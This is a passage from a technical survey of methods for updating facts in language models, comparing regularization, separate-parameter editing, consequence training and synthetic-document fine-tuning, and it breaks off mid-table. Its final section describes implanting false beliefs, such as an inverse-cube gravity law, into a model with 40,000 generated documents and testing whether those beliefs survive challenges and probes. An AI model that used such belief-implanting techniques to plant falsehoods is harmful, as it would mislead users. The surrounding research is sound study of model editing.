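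With self-distillation, the score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 after the first round to about 0.15 after the third, and the model learned the changed facts poorly. GRPO did better on both counts. Its score on changed facts averaged 1.6 points above the untrained model's, with a gain of 6.2 points in the second round, and its score on unchanged facts held up. GEPA, which rewrites the prompt and does not change the weights, learned the most changed facts, with a score of 0.24 in the last round, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26.

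The study calls the failure to revise outdated facts "catastrophic memorizing". It suggests that self-distillation pushes the model to blend new facts with its previous beliefs, which corrupts unrelated facts. This explains why the model learns changed facts poorly better than it explains the damage to unrelated facts. A pull toward old answers should protect unchanged facts, or at worst leave them unprotected if the training questions don't cover them. The study did not test the explanation, for example by varying the strength of the pull.

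The damage also disappears in a cleaner version of the test, reported in an appendix to the study. Many Wikipedia edits only change the formatting or the order of a list, and some relations have no single right answer. For example, one changed "fact" in the original test gives Buenos Aires as the twin city of São Paulo, although a city can have several twins. The cleaner version includes only well-defined relations, excludes edits that a language model judged cosmetic, and gives partial credit for nearly correct answers. In this version, self-distillation did not harm the unchanged facts, but the model did not learn the changed ones either. The model trained with GRPO scored about 0.22 on the last set of changed facts, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model, and again kept the unchanged ones.

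It isn't clear which of these changes to the test removed the damage. The fall from 0.30 to 0.15 also amounted to only seven or eight questions out of 50. In the cleaner version, self-distillation seems to have failed by learning too little, as we might expect if it keeps a model close to its old answers. But ordinary fine-tuning, which has no such constraint, learned nothing there either, perhaps because it used a third of the learning rate.

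The study used a different version of self-distillation from that of Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues. Their teacher changes along with the student, whereas the study used the model from the end of the previous round as the teacher and describes its effect as a pull toward the student's earlier outputs. The results are therefore weak evidence against the original method.

GRPO may have succeeded partly because it seldom changed anything. It scores each of the model's eight answers to a question relative to the others. If all eight are wrong, they get the same reward, so training on that question doesn't move the model toward the right answer. This must have happened often, given how few of the changed facts the model got right.

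### A penalty doesn't know which answers should change

The snapshot study did not test the consequences of changed facts, which are the hardest case for regularization. Huang and colleagues give the example of an edit that changes the US president from Biden to Trump. The First Lady should then change, but the capital and the currency should not. A penalty on outputs treats all three alike because it compares each new answer with the old one without accounting for whether the old one is still correct.

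Suppose a model gives a 95% chance that a company's head office is in France and a 5% chance that it is in the United Kingdom. If the company then moves to London, reversing these probabilities adds 2.65 to the KL divergence from the earlier model. Making the same reversal for a company that hasn't moved also adds 2.65, so a KL penalty discourages the correction as much as the mistake.

Training data counteracts the penalty for the new fact, but may not do so for facts that follow from it. Suppose the old model gives Paris 95% and London 5% when asked for the city. If we add a KL penalty to the loss on "London" and weight the two equally, the total is lowest when London has a probability of 52.5%. If the training data never mentions the country, only the penalty applies to that question, and it is lowest when France stays at 95%. The model would then slightly favor London as the city while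 remaining nearly certain that the country is France.

A hard constraint can do more damage. In the ferry model, suppose the protected set contains C, the total number of ferries, with its old answer of 1.5. If A is also protected, the weights can't move in any direction, and the model can't learn B. If A isn't protected, the weights move to (0, 1.5). The model then learns that there are no ferries at the south pier, but keeps the outdated total by raising the north pier from 1 to 1.5. The answers still add up, but the total and the north pier's answer, which had been correct, are now both wrong. AlphaEdit's random sample of Wikipedia could likewise include facts that a later edit should change, unless the developer removes them first.

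### The case for small updates

The argument so far assumes that a model stores each consequence as a separate answer. A model might instead work out the country when a user asks, by recalling that the head office is in London and that London is in the United Kingdom. To do this, it needs the new fact and an undamaged memory of where London is. A small update could add the fact and leave that memory intact, while a large one might add the fact but disrupt the knowledge needed to reason from it. O'Neill and colleagues found some damage of this kind in their twenty-fact experiment, where the model became worse at reasoning even from new facts in its prompt.

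Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues provide the most favourable evidence. They taught Qwen2.5-7B about natural disasters from 2025, which its training data did not cover. They then tested it with direct questions about the events and indirect ones, such as which countries needed international humanitarian aid that year.

| Method | Direct questions, every detail right | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
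| Further pretraining on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Fine-tuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| Correct article in the prompt | 91% | 100% |

Self-distillation nearly matched a model that had the article in its prompt, but staying close to the earlier model is only one possible reason. The teacher also had the source material in its prompt, so its answers could convey more than the short answers used in fine-tuning. The facts were new to the model, which scored 0% before training. It had no outdated answers about these events, so the experiment does not test whether a small update would replace them.

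Edits replace old answers. *SUIT* (2025) compares AlphaEdit with MEMIT on 100 single edits from RippleEdits, a benchmark of questions that depend on an edited fact.

| Type of question | AlphaEdit | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | 21.0% | 18.8% |
| Compositionality I | 48.2% | 25.6% |
| Compositionality II | 0% | 0% |
| Preservation | 100% | 7.4% |

AlphaEdit, which has the stricter protection, also did better than MEMIT on two of the three types of question that require inference, which supports the case for small updates. But MEMIT's results look suspiciously poor. It scored 100% on preservation in the 2023 tests by Cohen and colleagues, though with a different setup, so part of AlphaEdit's advantage may come from a weak run of MEMIT. AlphaEdit also still failed most of the questions that required inference.

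Small updates are therefore more likely to help when a model works out a consequence than when it has memorised one. The same model may do both. For example, it could work out the head office's new country from its new city, but still answer that French employment law covers the office's staff, because it memorised that sentence.

A developer can also change what the model stays close to. A frozen copy from before the update answers "France", so a penalty for moving away from that copy protects the old answer. If the same copy has the news of the move in its prompt, it will probably answer "the United Kingdom" and still give Tokyo as the capital of Japan. Distillation, which trains the model to match this prompted copy, would then correct the country and preserve the capital. This works only for the questions the developer trains on, and only if the prompted copy reasons correctly. The model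 may also still forget the new facts. In the twenty-fact experiment, distillation from a teacher of this kind preserved fewer of them than direct training on varied examples.

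## Does storing new knowledge in separate parameters keep beliefs consistent?

Unlike regularization, which lets the old weights change a little, parameter isolation freezes them and stores new knowledge in separate weights. This can protect old facts almost perfectly, and the best of these methods also retain thousands of new ones. But some questions depend on both an old fact and a new one, and storing them separately makes them harder to combine.

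In the ferry model, suppose we keep the old weights (0.5, 0.5) and train a separate copy on B, the number of ferries at the south pier, until the copy's weights reach (0, 0.5). A router selects which set of weights to use for each question. For A it uses the old weights, which output 1, and for B it uses the copy, which outputs 0. Both answers are correct. But for C, the total, the old weights output 1.5 and the copy outputs 0.5. The right answer is 1, so C is wrong whichever set the router selects.

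In earlier versions of this example, a single set of weights kept the three answers consistent, but the answers now come from two sets, and nothing ensures that they agree.

### A codebook of corrections

GRACE, an editing method from 2023, leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds a codebook to one of its middle layers. Each entry has a key, which is the hidden state that the edited question produces at that layer, and a value, which is a replacement output that leads to the new answer. For each incoming question, GRACE finds the nearest key. If the question's hidden state falls within a set radius of that key, GRACE replaces the layer's output with the stored value. Otherwise the model runs as usual. A new edit can add an entry, widen an existing entry's radius or split an entry in two.

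No radius gives the right total for the ferries. If we treat each input as a hidden state, the key for B is (1, 0). A's input, (1, 1), is 1 away from that key, and C's input, (2, 1), is about 1.41 away. With a radius below 1, C keeps its outdated answer of 1.5. Any radius large enough to reach C also reaches A, so both get B's answer of 0.

Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2025), in *MEMOIR*, used GRACE to make 1,000 edits to LLaMA-3-8B. The model scored 100% on the edited questions and 100% on unrelated ones, but only 37% when the edited questions were reworded. With Mistral-7B, the score on reworded questions was 2%.

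### Side memories and sparse masks

WISE (2024) copies one of the model's feed-forward weight matrices and makes every edit in the copy, called the side memory. A router uses the activations a prompt produces to choose between the original matrix and the side memory. To limit interference among the edits, WISE trains them in partly separate portions of the side memory and then merges the portions. In *Knowledge Updating?*, He, Song and Sun (2025) object that WISE is less suitable when a model has to write its own answer, because it corrects individual tokens.

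MEMOIR, the method of Wang and colleagues, adds a memory matrix that is the same size as one of the model's feed-forward matrices and starts out filled with zeros. For each edit, it takes the 14,336 activations entering that layer and finds the 4,096 largest. A fixed shuffle then maps their positions to 4,096 columns of the memory, and training changes only those columns. The layer's output becomes

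W₀a + W_m(m ⊙ a).

Here, a is the list of activations, W₀ is the original matrix, and W_m is the memory. The mask m is 1 for the chosen columns and 0 for the rest, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Similar questions produce similar activations, so they get similar masks. The shuffle moves the edits away from the columns with the largest activations, which many different questions use.

To answer a question, MEMOIR compares the question's mask with the masks of all past edits. If the closest one overlaps by at least 40%, the model uses the memory with that edit's mask. Otherwise, it uses only the original weights. Without this matching step, MEMOIR's score on unrelated questions fell from 100% to 68%.

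The edits partly overlap, because each mask covers 29% of the columns. Two masks chosen at random, each covering 4,096 columns, would share about 1,170. MEMOIR still preserves edits well. These are its scores for LLaMA-3-8B after 1,000 edits, alongside those of AlphaEdit, which changes the original weights.

| Method | Edited questions | Reworded questions | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
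| GRACE | 100% | 37% | 100% |
| WISE | 66% | 64% | 100% |
| MEMOIR | 94% | 85% | 100% |
| AlphaEdit | 84% | 77% | 56% |

After 15,000 edits, MEMOIR scored 87% on the edited questions and GRACE scored 99%, while AlphaEdit scored 2%. Storing edits separately therefore has a large advantage when a developer needs to make thousands of them. WISE fell to 43%, so a separate memory alone does not stop edits from overwriting each other.

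### Questions that depend on an edit

Wang and colleagues also tested LLaMA-3 on edits from RippleEdits, the benchmark of dependent questions. In one edit, the model learns that the country associated with the Academy Award for Best Picture is the Wassoulou Empire, a former state in West Africa. It should then name Africa as the award's continent.

| Method | The edited fact, 100 edits | Logical generalization, 10 edits | Logical generalization, 100 edits |
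|---|---|---|---|
| GRACE | 96% | 0% | 1% |
| WISE | 68% | 2% | 10% |
| MEMOIR | 98% | 27% | 20% |
| AlphaEdit | 90% | 13% | 22% |
| MEMIT | 1% | 27% | 0% |

With GRACE, the model nearly always gave the new fact but almost never gave its consequence. MEMOIR did much better on consequences, but MEMIT matched it after ten edits and AlphaEdit matched it after 100, and both of these methods change shared weights. MEMOIR's separate memory helped the model keep the edits but did not clearly help it reason from them. The scores for ten edits are based on few questions, so small differences between them are not reliable.

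MEMOIR is also limited to using the mask of one past edit at a time, so if a question depends on two edited facts, the model gets full access to only one of them.

GRACE also scored just 5% to 10% on other facts about the edited subjects, although it doesn't change any weights. This may be because its codebook responds to almost any question about an edited subject. But the comparison has no score for the unedited model, which may also have gotten those facts wrong.

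Evaluating with teacher forcing can inflate these methods' scores, because the model sees the correct earlier tokens of an answer while it predicts each next one. Jung, Son and Lim (2026), in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, also had models write their answers without this help. After a long series of edits to LLaMA-3.1-8B, GRACE scored 31.0% on the edited facts with teacher forcing and 3.5% without it. WISE scored 47.9% and 19.3%.

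On questions that take several steps of reasoning, GRACE scored 6.0%, WISE 2.8%, and GLIME, the method of Jung and colleagues, 18.4%. GLIME trains shared weights, replays earlier edits, and removes the part of each gradient that would disturb them. However, on edited facts from the ZsRE question set, GRACE scored 37.8% in these tests even with teacher forcing, compared with 100% in earlier tests by Wang and colleagues on the same set. The two setups must differ in some important way, and GLIME's lead may partly reflect a poor setup for GRACE.

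### Why a two-step question can miss an edit

GRACE, WISE and MEMOIR each store their edits at a single layer. *CaKE* (Yao, Fang et al., 2025) argues that this causes trouble on two-step questions because a model works through the steps in order, from early layers to late ones.

When a language model answers "What is the official currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located?", its early layers identify France, its middle layers carry "France" and "currency" to the last token, and its later layers find the answer. Yao and colleagues tested this account by replacing the internal representation of France at the last token with that of China, which should change the answer to the renminbi. Such replacements had the expected effect in 85% of cases for LLaMA3-8B and 97% for Qwen2.5-7B. Replacing "currency" with another relation, such as "capital", worked only about 55% of the time,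 so that part of the account is less certain.

Suppose a developer edits the city of a company's head office from Paris to London, and someone then asks which country the office is in. The model's early layers retrieve the city, and its later layers retrieve that city's country. An edit in a late layer, as in WISE, takes effect only after the early layers have retrieved Paris, so the model still outputs France.

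An edit in an early layer, as in ROME, has the opposite weakness. If someone asks for the head office of the company that makes a certain product, the model has to identify the company first, and by then its computation has passed the edited layer. It then uses the old fact and answers Paris. In both cases, the model can still answer London when someone asks directly where the company has its head office.

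As this account predicts, Yao and colleagues found that WISE did worse when the edited fact was the first step of a question than when it was the second, and that the reverse was true for ROME.

The choice of layer can't be the only problem, though. In LLaMA3-8B, LoRA scored 27.6% on multi-step questions from MQuAKE, hardly better than WISE's 24.0%, although LoRA usually trains many layers. Models also often fail to combine two unedited facts. WISE, which stores edits in a separate memory, still did better on the multi-step questions than ROME, which changes the original weights. ROME got only 17.6% of them right, even though it got 86.8% of the individual steps right, compared with 38.2% for WISE.

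A developer can avoid the problem of layers by putting the new fact in the prompt, where the model reads it from the first layer onward. He et al. recommend this after testing ten editing methods, none of which did well on every measure. Their system stores new facts as text outside the model. A search finds the facts that best match a question, and the model checks whether they are relevant before using them. But the search is a kind of router too, and it can miss a relevant fact. For example, a question about which employment law covers the head office staff may not retrieve the fact that the office moved.

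### Two facts in two adapters

Chen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, tested whether a model can combine facts stored in separate modules. They trained one LoRA adapter on who is married to whom and another on where people live. For example, the first might learn that Zint's spouse is Frosk, and the second that Frosk lives in Narik. The model then had to work out where Zint's spouse lives.

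Chen and colleagues combined the two adapters either by averaging their weights or by using Arrow, a method that chooses adapters for each token by comparing the token's hidden state with each adapter's main directions. With just these two adapters, accuracy stayed below 10% in models with 3 to 70 billion weights, even when they prompted the model to reason step by step. Accuracy improved when they added a third adapter trained directly on where each person's spouse lives, though this did not always work in the smaller models.

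Chen and colleagues also prove a related result for a simplified one-layer model. An adapter that changes a single fact responds to hidden states that resemble the question it was trained on. A two-step question partly resembles both original questions, so both adapters respond, and the model produces a mixture of their answers instead of using the first answer to look up the second. They argue that weighted averages and larger collections of adapters have the same weakness. This could matter for systems with more elaborate routers, such as MeteoRA, which *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026) describes as using a learned gate to activate several adapters for each token.

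The proof does not fully explain the experiment, because real models have many layers. Writing out its reasoning should also have helped the model, since it could first write "Frosk" and then recall where Frosk lives. This did not help, which suggests that combining the adapters may also have made each fact harder to recall.

### Adapters at right angles

O-LoRA trains a new adapter for each task and pushes it to respond to different directions in the model's hidden states from those of earlier adapters. A LoRA addition is a product BA, and each row of A is a direction that the adapter responds to. In the version that O'Neill and colleagues tested, training on fact k minimises

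loss on fact k + λ × Σ ‖A_i A_kᵀ‖², summed over all earlier adapters i and all adapted weight matrices.

Each entry of A_i A_kᵀ is the inner product of one direction from the old adapter and one from the new adapter, and the bars denote the sum of the squared entries. If the old adapter has the single direction (1, 1) and the new one has (1, 0), the inner product is 1 and the penalty is λ. If the new direction is instead (1, −1), the inner product and the penalty are both zero.

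In the ferry model, this would work perfectly if A were stored in an earlier adapter with direction (1, 1). A strong penalty would make the adapter for B use the direction (1, −1), and training would reach (0, 1), as it did with AlphaEdit's constraint. But if A is in the original weights, there is no earlier adapter to avoid, so the penalty does not protect A.

O'Neill and colleagues tried this penalty in their twenty-fact experiment, training adapters on some of the attention weights. The penalty reduced the average overlap between adapters from 0.0076 to 0.0029, on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy on questions that apply or combine the first nineteen facts was 44.4% without the penalty and 46.7% with it, a difference too small to establish an improvement. When they merged each adapter into the weights before training the next, accuracy was 45.6%, though those adapters covered more of the model's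 weights.

The penalty had little overlap to remove. Two random sets of 16 directions in a space of 2,560 dimensions, the size of this model's hidden states, would overlap by about 16/2,560, or 0.006. The adapters were therefore close to perpendicular from the start, but they still interfered with each other.

One likely reason is that the model applies every adapter to every question, even though the facts are stored in separate adapters. It computes W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ and so on, which is the same as using one merged matrix. The hidden state for an old question will also usually have some component along the new adapter's directions, even if the old adapter ignores those directions, so the new adapter will usually change the layer's output for that question.

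### Updating a few memory slots

Sparse memory fine-tuning relies on an unusual kind of model, one with a memory layer. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) took a model with 1.3 billion weights and replaced one of its feed-forward blocks with a pool of a million memory slots. For each token, the layer compares the hidden state with a key for each slot, picks the 32 best matches for each of its four attention-like heads, and combines the contents of those slots.

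During an update, only the slots that are specific to the new material change. The method scores each slot with a formula from document search:

score = (share of this batch's reads that go to the slot) × log((N + 1) / (n + 1)).

N is the number of sample batches of general text, here 1,000, and n is the number of those batches that use the slot. If a slot gets 2% of the reads and 9 of the 1,000 batches use it, its score is 0.02 × log(1,001/10), or about 0.09. A slot that gets 5% of the reads but is used by every batch scores 0. Such a slot probably serves a general purpose such as grammar. Training changes only the highest-scoring slots.

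Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts in sequence, changing up to 500 slots at each step. With these sparse updates, its score on a separate set of general questions fell by 11%, compared with 71% with LoRA and 89% with full fine-tuning, and it learned the new facts at least as well. The sparse updates used a different optimizer from the other two methods, but they also caused less forgetting when all three used the same one. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to pretrained models and also reports little forgetting.

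With this method, the model can combine changed and unchanged slots when answering any question, because no router chooses between the old model and the new. This should make it easier to use old and new facts together than it is with GRACE. However, Lin and colleagues' two learning tasks test the model with direct questions about the new material, so they do not show whether it also updates what follows from that material.

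### Fifty updates with Cortex

Some of the best recent results come from Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cortex*. Cortex has two versions, which store knowledge differently:

- Cortex-Structural adds new units to the model's feed-forward blocks and leaves the existing weights as they were.
- Cortex-Synaptic adds low-rank changes to the existing feed-forward matrices, as LoRA does.

Both versions freeze the results of earlier updates and train only the newest additions. Neither has a router, so every token passes through all the additions, and a developer can merge them into an ordinary model. To teach a fact, Cortex has the model write questions for which the fact would be useful, then trains on those questions by self-distillation. It also replays questions about earlier facts, using answers from the model as it was just before the update.

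Zhang and colleagues applied 50 edits in sequence to Qwen2.5-14B and measured how much of the improvement from having the facts in the prompt remained after the facts were removed. The Structural version kept 88.9% and the Synaptic version 80.6%, compared with 28.5% for ROME, the best of the other methods. WISE dropped from 52.0% just after each edit to 28.0% at the end. The Structural version also retained 99.8% of the model's original performance on other questions.

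| Measure | Structural | Synaptic |
|---|---|---|
| The edited facts, after all 50 edits | 95.3% | 95.6% |
| Questions that require reasoning from them, just after each edit | 52.4% | 36.1% |
| The same questions, after all 50 edits | 49.4% | 30.7% |
| Early facts after 25 later edits, with replay | over 96% | over 96% |
| Early facts after 25 later edits, without replay | 40.5% | 8.0% |

The two versions recall the facts equally well, but the Structural version is much better at using them. Most of the gap between recall and use is present immediately after each edit, so later forgetting explains little of it. Each fact has one question that tests recall and one that tests use. For at least 95.3 − 49.4 = 45.9% of the facts, the Structural version must therefore typically state the new fact but miss the question that depends on it, compared with at least 64.9% for the Synaptic version. These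 misses may not all be contradictions, because the model might give an evasive answer instead of an outdated one.

Some of these failures probably reflect the model's general difficulty with reasoning. The 88.9% figure compares the edited model with one that has the facts in its prompt, across direct questions, paraphrases and questions that require reasoning. The edited model misses half of the reasoning questions, so the figure can be that high only if the prompted model averaged at most about 92% over the three kinds, which means it must have missed a fair number of questions too.

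The last two rows of the table show that parameter isolation alone can fail to prevent forgetting. Without replay, the model lost most of its early facts even though training never changed the weights that stored them, because later additions changed the calculation that uses those weights. The Structural version lost less, so new units seem to give some protection, but most of the protection came from replay.

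Zhang and colleagues also trained LoRA on Cortex's data, with replay. In one version, as the edits accumulated, the model continued to answer direct questions well but became worse at questions that required reasoning from the facts. A developer who tested only direct questions would have missed this decline. The 50 facts were chosen to be compatible with one another, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when a later update replaces an earlier one.

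### Merging the modules

Merging a module into the main weights lets the model use one set of weights for every question. In the ferry model, the copy trained on B differs from the old weights by (−0.5, 0), and we can add all or half of this difference to the old weights.

| Arrangement | Answer to A | Answer to B | Answer to C | Do A and B add up to C? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, old weights answer C | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | No |
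| Separate, copy answers C | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | No |
| Fully merged, weights (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Half merged, weights (0.25, 0.5) | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 | Yes |
| Weights that fit everything, (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |

Merging makes the answers consistent again but also brings back interference. Merging fully gives exactly the weights that ordinary training on B produces. Merging halfway gives the same weights as the diagonal penalty with λ = 1, where two errors cancel to give the right total.

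Merging separate parameters into one set of weights may not make a deep network's beliefs consistent. When Chen and colleagues averaged two adapters, the resulting model still couldn't combine the two facts the adapters had stored.

A developer can instead consolidate the modules by training a single set of weights to reproduce their answers. This is replay in which the modules supply the old and new answers, and Cortex's replay works similarly. In the ferry model, with the old weights answering A and the copy answering B, consolidation again leads to (0, 1).

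However, the developer has to leave C out of the training questions because both modules answer it wrongly. Training on either answer would do the same kind of damage as replaying an outdated total.

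## Does training on a fact's consequences keep beliefs consistent?

When a developer consolidated the two ferry modules, they had to leave the total number of ferries out of the training questions because both modules got it wrong. They could instead work out the right total and train on that. Suppose we train the original two-weight model on B (no ferries at the south pier) and a new answer to C (the total), without replaying A (the north pier). The table shows where training ends for three different totals.

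| Total used in training | Weights | Answer to A | Answer to B | Answer to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.5 (outdated) | (0, 1.5) | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 (miscalculated) | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

With the correct total, the model also answers A correctly, although it never trained on A, because the total and one pier determine the other. With a wrong total, the model gets A wrong too, but the three answers still add up, so a consistency test would miss the error. Training on consequences can therefore protect old facts as well as update dependent ones, but only if the consequences are right.

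The model itself usually generates the consequences it is trained on. The developer puts the new fact in the prompt, has the model write out what follows, and trains it on the results. This approach takes advantage of the fact that models often reason better from a fact in the prompt than from one edited into their weights.

### Deductive closure training

Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024), in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*, turned this idea into a training procedure. The deductive closure of a set of claims is everything that follows logically from them. Their method has four steps:

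1. The model reads a claim and writes other statements that follow from it or contradict it.
2. As an optional check, the model judges whether each statement really does follow from the claim or contradict it.
3. The method decides which statements to treat as true.
4. The model trains on those statements.

The third step is simple for an update because the developer vouches for the new fact, so the method discards whatever conflicts with it. If nobody vouches for the original claim, the method looks for the most probable contradiction-free set of truth values.

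Suppose the model gives a 60% probability to "Country music originated in the United Kingdom", 20% to its consequence "The UK is famous for country music", and 90% to the contradictory claim that country music originated in the United States. If the first claim is true, the second must be true and the third false, which scores 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.012. If the first claim is false, the other two can take their more likely values, which scores 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.288. The second score is higher, so the method rejects the first claim even though the model gave it a 60% probability. The same calculation could reject a true new fact that conflicts with the model's other beliefs, so the developer has to fix the new fact as true.

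Akyürek and colleagues tested the method on Llama-2-7B, now an old model. In one test, the model generated the original claims itself, without outside facts. They then showed it 250 pairs of similar claims, one true and one false, such as that the actress Zendaya grew up in the United States and that she grew up in Scotland. The share of pairs in which the model called both claims true fell from 34.4% to 19.2%. Part of this gain came from the model calling more claims false in general, as the accuracy figures imply that the share in which it called both false rose from 18.4% to 27.6%. Calling both false isn't necessarily a contradiction, since Zendaya could have grown up somewhere else, but one of the two answers is still wrong.

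For updates, Akyürek and colleagues used altered facts from MQuAKE and asked questions that take several steps of reasoning from them.

| Method | 10 edits | 100 edits | 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the new facts alone | 0.7% | 6.7% | 4.1% |
| MEMIT | 11.1% | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| Deductive closure training | 30.0% | 18.9% | 15.4% |

Training on consequences was clearly better than training on the facts alone. But accuracy halved as the number of edits rose from 10 to 1,000, and at 1,000 edits the model missed about 85% of the questions.

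The method also helped with reversed facts. A model that learns that Jennifer Lawrence's mother is Karen Lawrence should be able to name Karen Lawrence's child. The model answered 2.2% of these reversed questions correctly after ordinary fine-tuning and 48.3% after deductive closure training. On two other sets of facts, which pair people with descriptions of them, the method raised accuracy on reversed questions only from 3% or 4% to between 10% and 16%. Akyürek and colleagues generated the consequences with a general prompt that didn't ask for reversals. They expect that a prompt written for this test could easily generate all the right answers, so the model may have failed many of the remaining questions because it never wrote down the reversed facts.

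### Questions that need the new fact

Training a model on a list of consequences teaches it more facts but doesn't train it to use them. In *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026) instead train the model on questions it can answer only by combining the new fact with what it learned earlier.

In one example, the new fact is that Robert Sterling, an invented person, is the chief executive of McDonald's. A separate language model writes a short news story about his appointment. The model being updated recalls related facts, such as the company's slogan, and uses them to write questions such as "What is the slogan of the company led by Robert Sterling?" A filter removes questions that don't require the new fact. The model is then trained by self-distillation, with the story in the teacher's prompt but usually not in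 the student's.

The student can learn from the teacher's final answers alone or from its written reasoning as well. Gao and colleagues tried both with Qwen3-32B on two sets of facts. FictBio contains 38 realistic changes, such as new heads of government, with invented people in the positions. The other set contains 341 altered facts from MQuAKE, many of them implausible. The table gives portability scores when the model reasons in writing before it answers.

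| Training | FictBio, one new fact | FictBio, two or three new facts | MQuAKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 3.6% | 20.8% | 14.2% |
| Fine-tuning on direct questions | 83.5% | 37.5% | 27.1% |
| Distillation on direct questions, answers only | 92.0% | 84.4% | 41.8% |
| Distillation on direct questions, with reasoning | 44.4% | 45.8% | 60.8% |
| Distillation on multi-step questions, answers only | 94.4% | 99.0% | 43.6% |
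| Distillation on multi-step questions, with reasoning | 89.8% | 58.3% | 83.0% |

Training on multi-step questions added little for realistic changes that involve one new fact. Distillation on direct questions had already reached 92.0%, so most of the benefit came from the teacher and its story. Multi-step questions helped more when the test combined several new facts. For example, the model had to name the head of the local government in the city where Android's developer has its headquarters, after updates had moved Google to New York and given the city a new mayor. Each training question was built around a single new fact, so the model had apparently learned to combine facts in ways it hadn't practised. This is encouraging, but that part of the test has only 32 questions.

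The test questions resemble the training questions, so the scores may overstate how well the method works. Both sets often ask for the leader of a person's home country, for example. However, the model did almost as well when Gao and colleagues reworded the test as true-or-false, multiple-choice or fill-in-the-blank questions. The method also scored highest on a third set of questions, which require operations such as counting, sorting and comparing. It averaged 78.9% on these without written reasoning, compared with 65.5% for distillation on direct questions.

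### Reasoning can bring back the old belief

The best form of training depended on how plausible the facts were. On MQuAKE, the model trained only on final answers scored 89.0% when it answered immediately and 43.6% when it reasoned first. In one case, it generated the altered fact that the American Harry Kendall Thaw had been married to the Indian film director Vishal Bhardwaj, labeled it "fictional", and reverted to what it had learned in pretraining. Such a model could give a user the new answer or the old one, depending on whether it reasons first.

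Training on the teacher's reasoning largely fixed this, raising the score to 83.0%. But when the facts were realistic, it lowered the score from 99.0% to 58.3% on questions that combine several of them. Gao and colleagues found that the student sometimes copied intermediate steps from the teacher's reasoning that were irrelevant to the question. A developer with both ordinary and surprising updates would lose accuracy on one kind or the other, whether or not they trained on the reasoning.

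The results also depend heavily on the story. When Gao and colleagues gave the teacher only a bare statement of each fact, the model trained on its reasoning recalled 10.5% of the FictBio facts, compared with 100% when the teacher had a story. On MQuAKE, portability fell from 83.0% to 4.0%. Without the story, the teacher's reasoning included remarks that the fact conflicted with real-world knowledge but that the teacher had to go along with the user. The student apparently learned to treat the fact as a premise supplied for one question. A prompted copy of the model is therefore a good teacher only if its reasoning treats the new fact as true, because the student can also learn to reproduce any reservations in that reasoning.

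### Updates in five batches

Gao and colleagues also divided the facts into five batches and trained on one after another. On MQuAKE, the model answered 91.2% of the multi-step questions correctly just after the first batch. After the fifth, it answered 82.9% of those about the four earlier batches correctly, compared with 14.2% for AlphaEdit. The drop from 91.2% to 82.9% is modest by the standards of other sequential experiments, though five large batches are a much gentler test than hundreds of separate updates.

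The FictBio results are less reassuring. After five batches, the model still answered 93.8% of the questions about a single earlier fact correctly. On the 32 questions that combine several new facts, it scored 54.2%, compared with 99.0% when it had learned all the facts together, a difference of about 14 questions. The reason is unclear. The drop appeared only when the model reasoned in writing; when it answered immediately, it scored 73.4% after separate batches and 71.9% after joint training.

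If this result holds up in a larger test, it points to a failure that would be easy to miss. The model would correctly answer questions that combine any one new fact with old knowledge, but fail on questions that combine facts from different updates.

### Forty thousand documents for one fact

Synthetic document fine-tuning trains a model on many generated documents that all presuppose a new fact. A recipe, a news report and a textbook chapter will each include different consequences of that fact, so the documents don't need to list the consequences one by one.

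In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked how deeply models believe facts taught this way. They defined belief depth as how much an implanted fact behaves like one learned in ordinary pretraining. A deep belief affects related tasks, withstands challenges, and has internal representations like those of true statements. They tested 24 false facts in four classes.

| Class | Example of a false fact |
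|---|---|
| After the model's knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 |
| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf tour in 2022 |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law |

Each fact came with a several-paragraph description of a world in which it is true. This helps with the objection that a new fact can be compatible with many possible worlds. If gravity follows an inverse-cube law, for example, it isn't obvious whether the Earth's year has a different length. The description can settle such questions, so the documents can agree with each other.

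Slocum and colleagues implanted the facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, using three methods:

- For prompting, a language model wrote 20 persuasive system prompts for each fact, and the researchers used the most effective one.
- For AlphaEdit, they broke the description into single-sentence claims and edited in each one.
- For synthetic document fine-tuning, a language model listed kinds of documents, thought of specific ideas for each kind, and wrote and revised the texts. Llama then trained a LoRA adapter on 40,000 of these documents and 40,000 ordinary web texts.

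### Testing the depth of a belief

To test generality, Slocum and colleagues set tasks that involved the fact only indirectly. One false fact was that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a bakery kitchen, and estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Another language model judged whether each answer fit the false fact or the true one, and the scores leave out ambiguous answers.

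To test robustness, they told the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense. They also asked it to find the errors in a text based on the false fact and had another language model argue against the fact over four turns.

They trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's hidden states to separate true statements from false ones. They then checked how the probe classified the implanted fact and the true fact it replaced.

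| Method | Use in related tasks | Under challenge | Ordinary truth probe |
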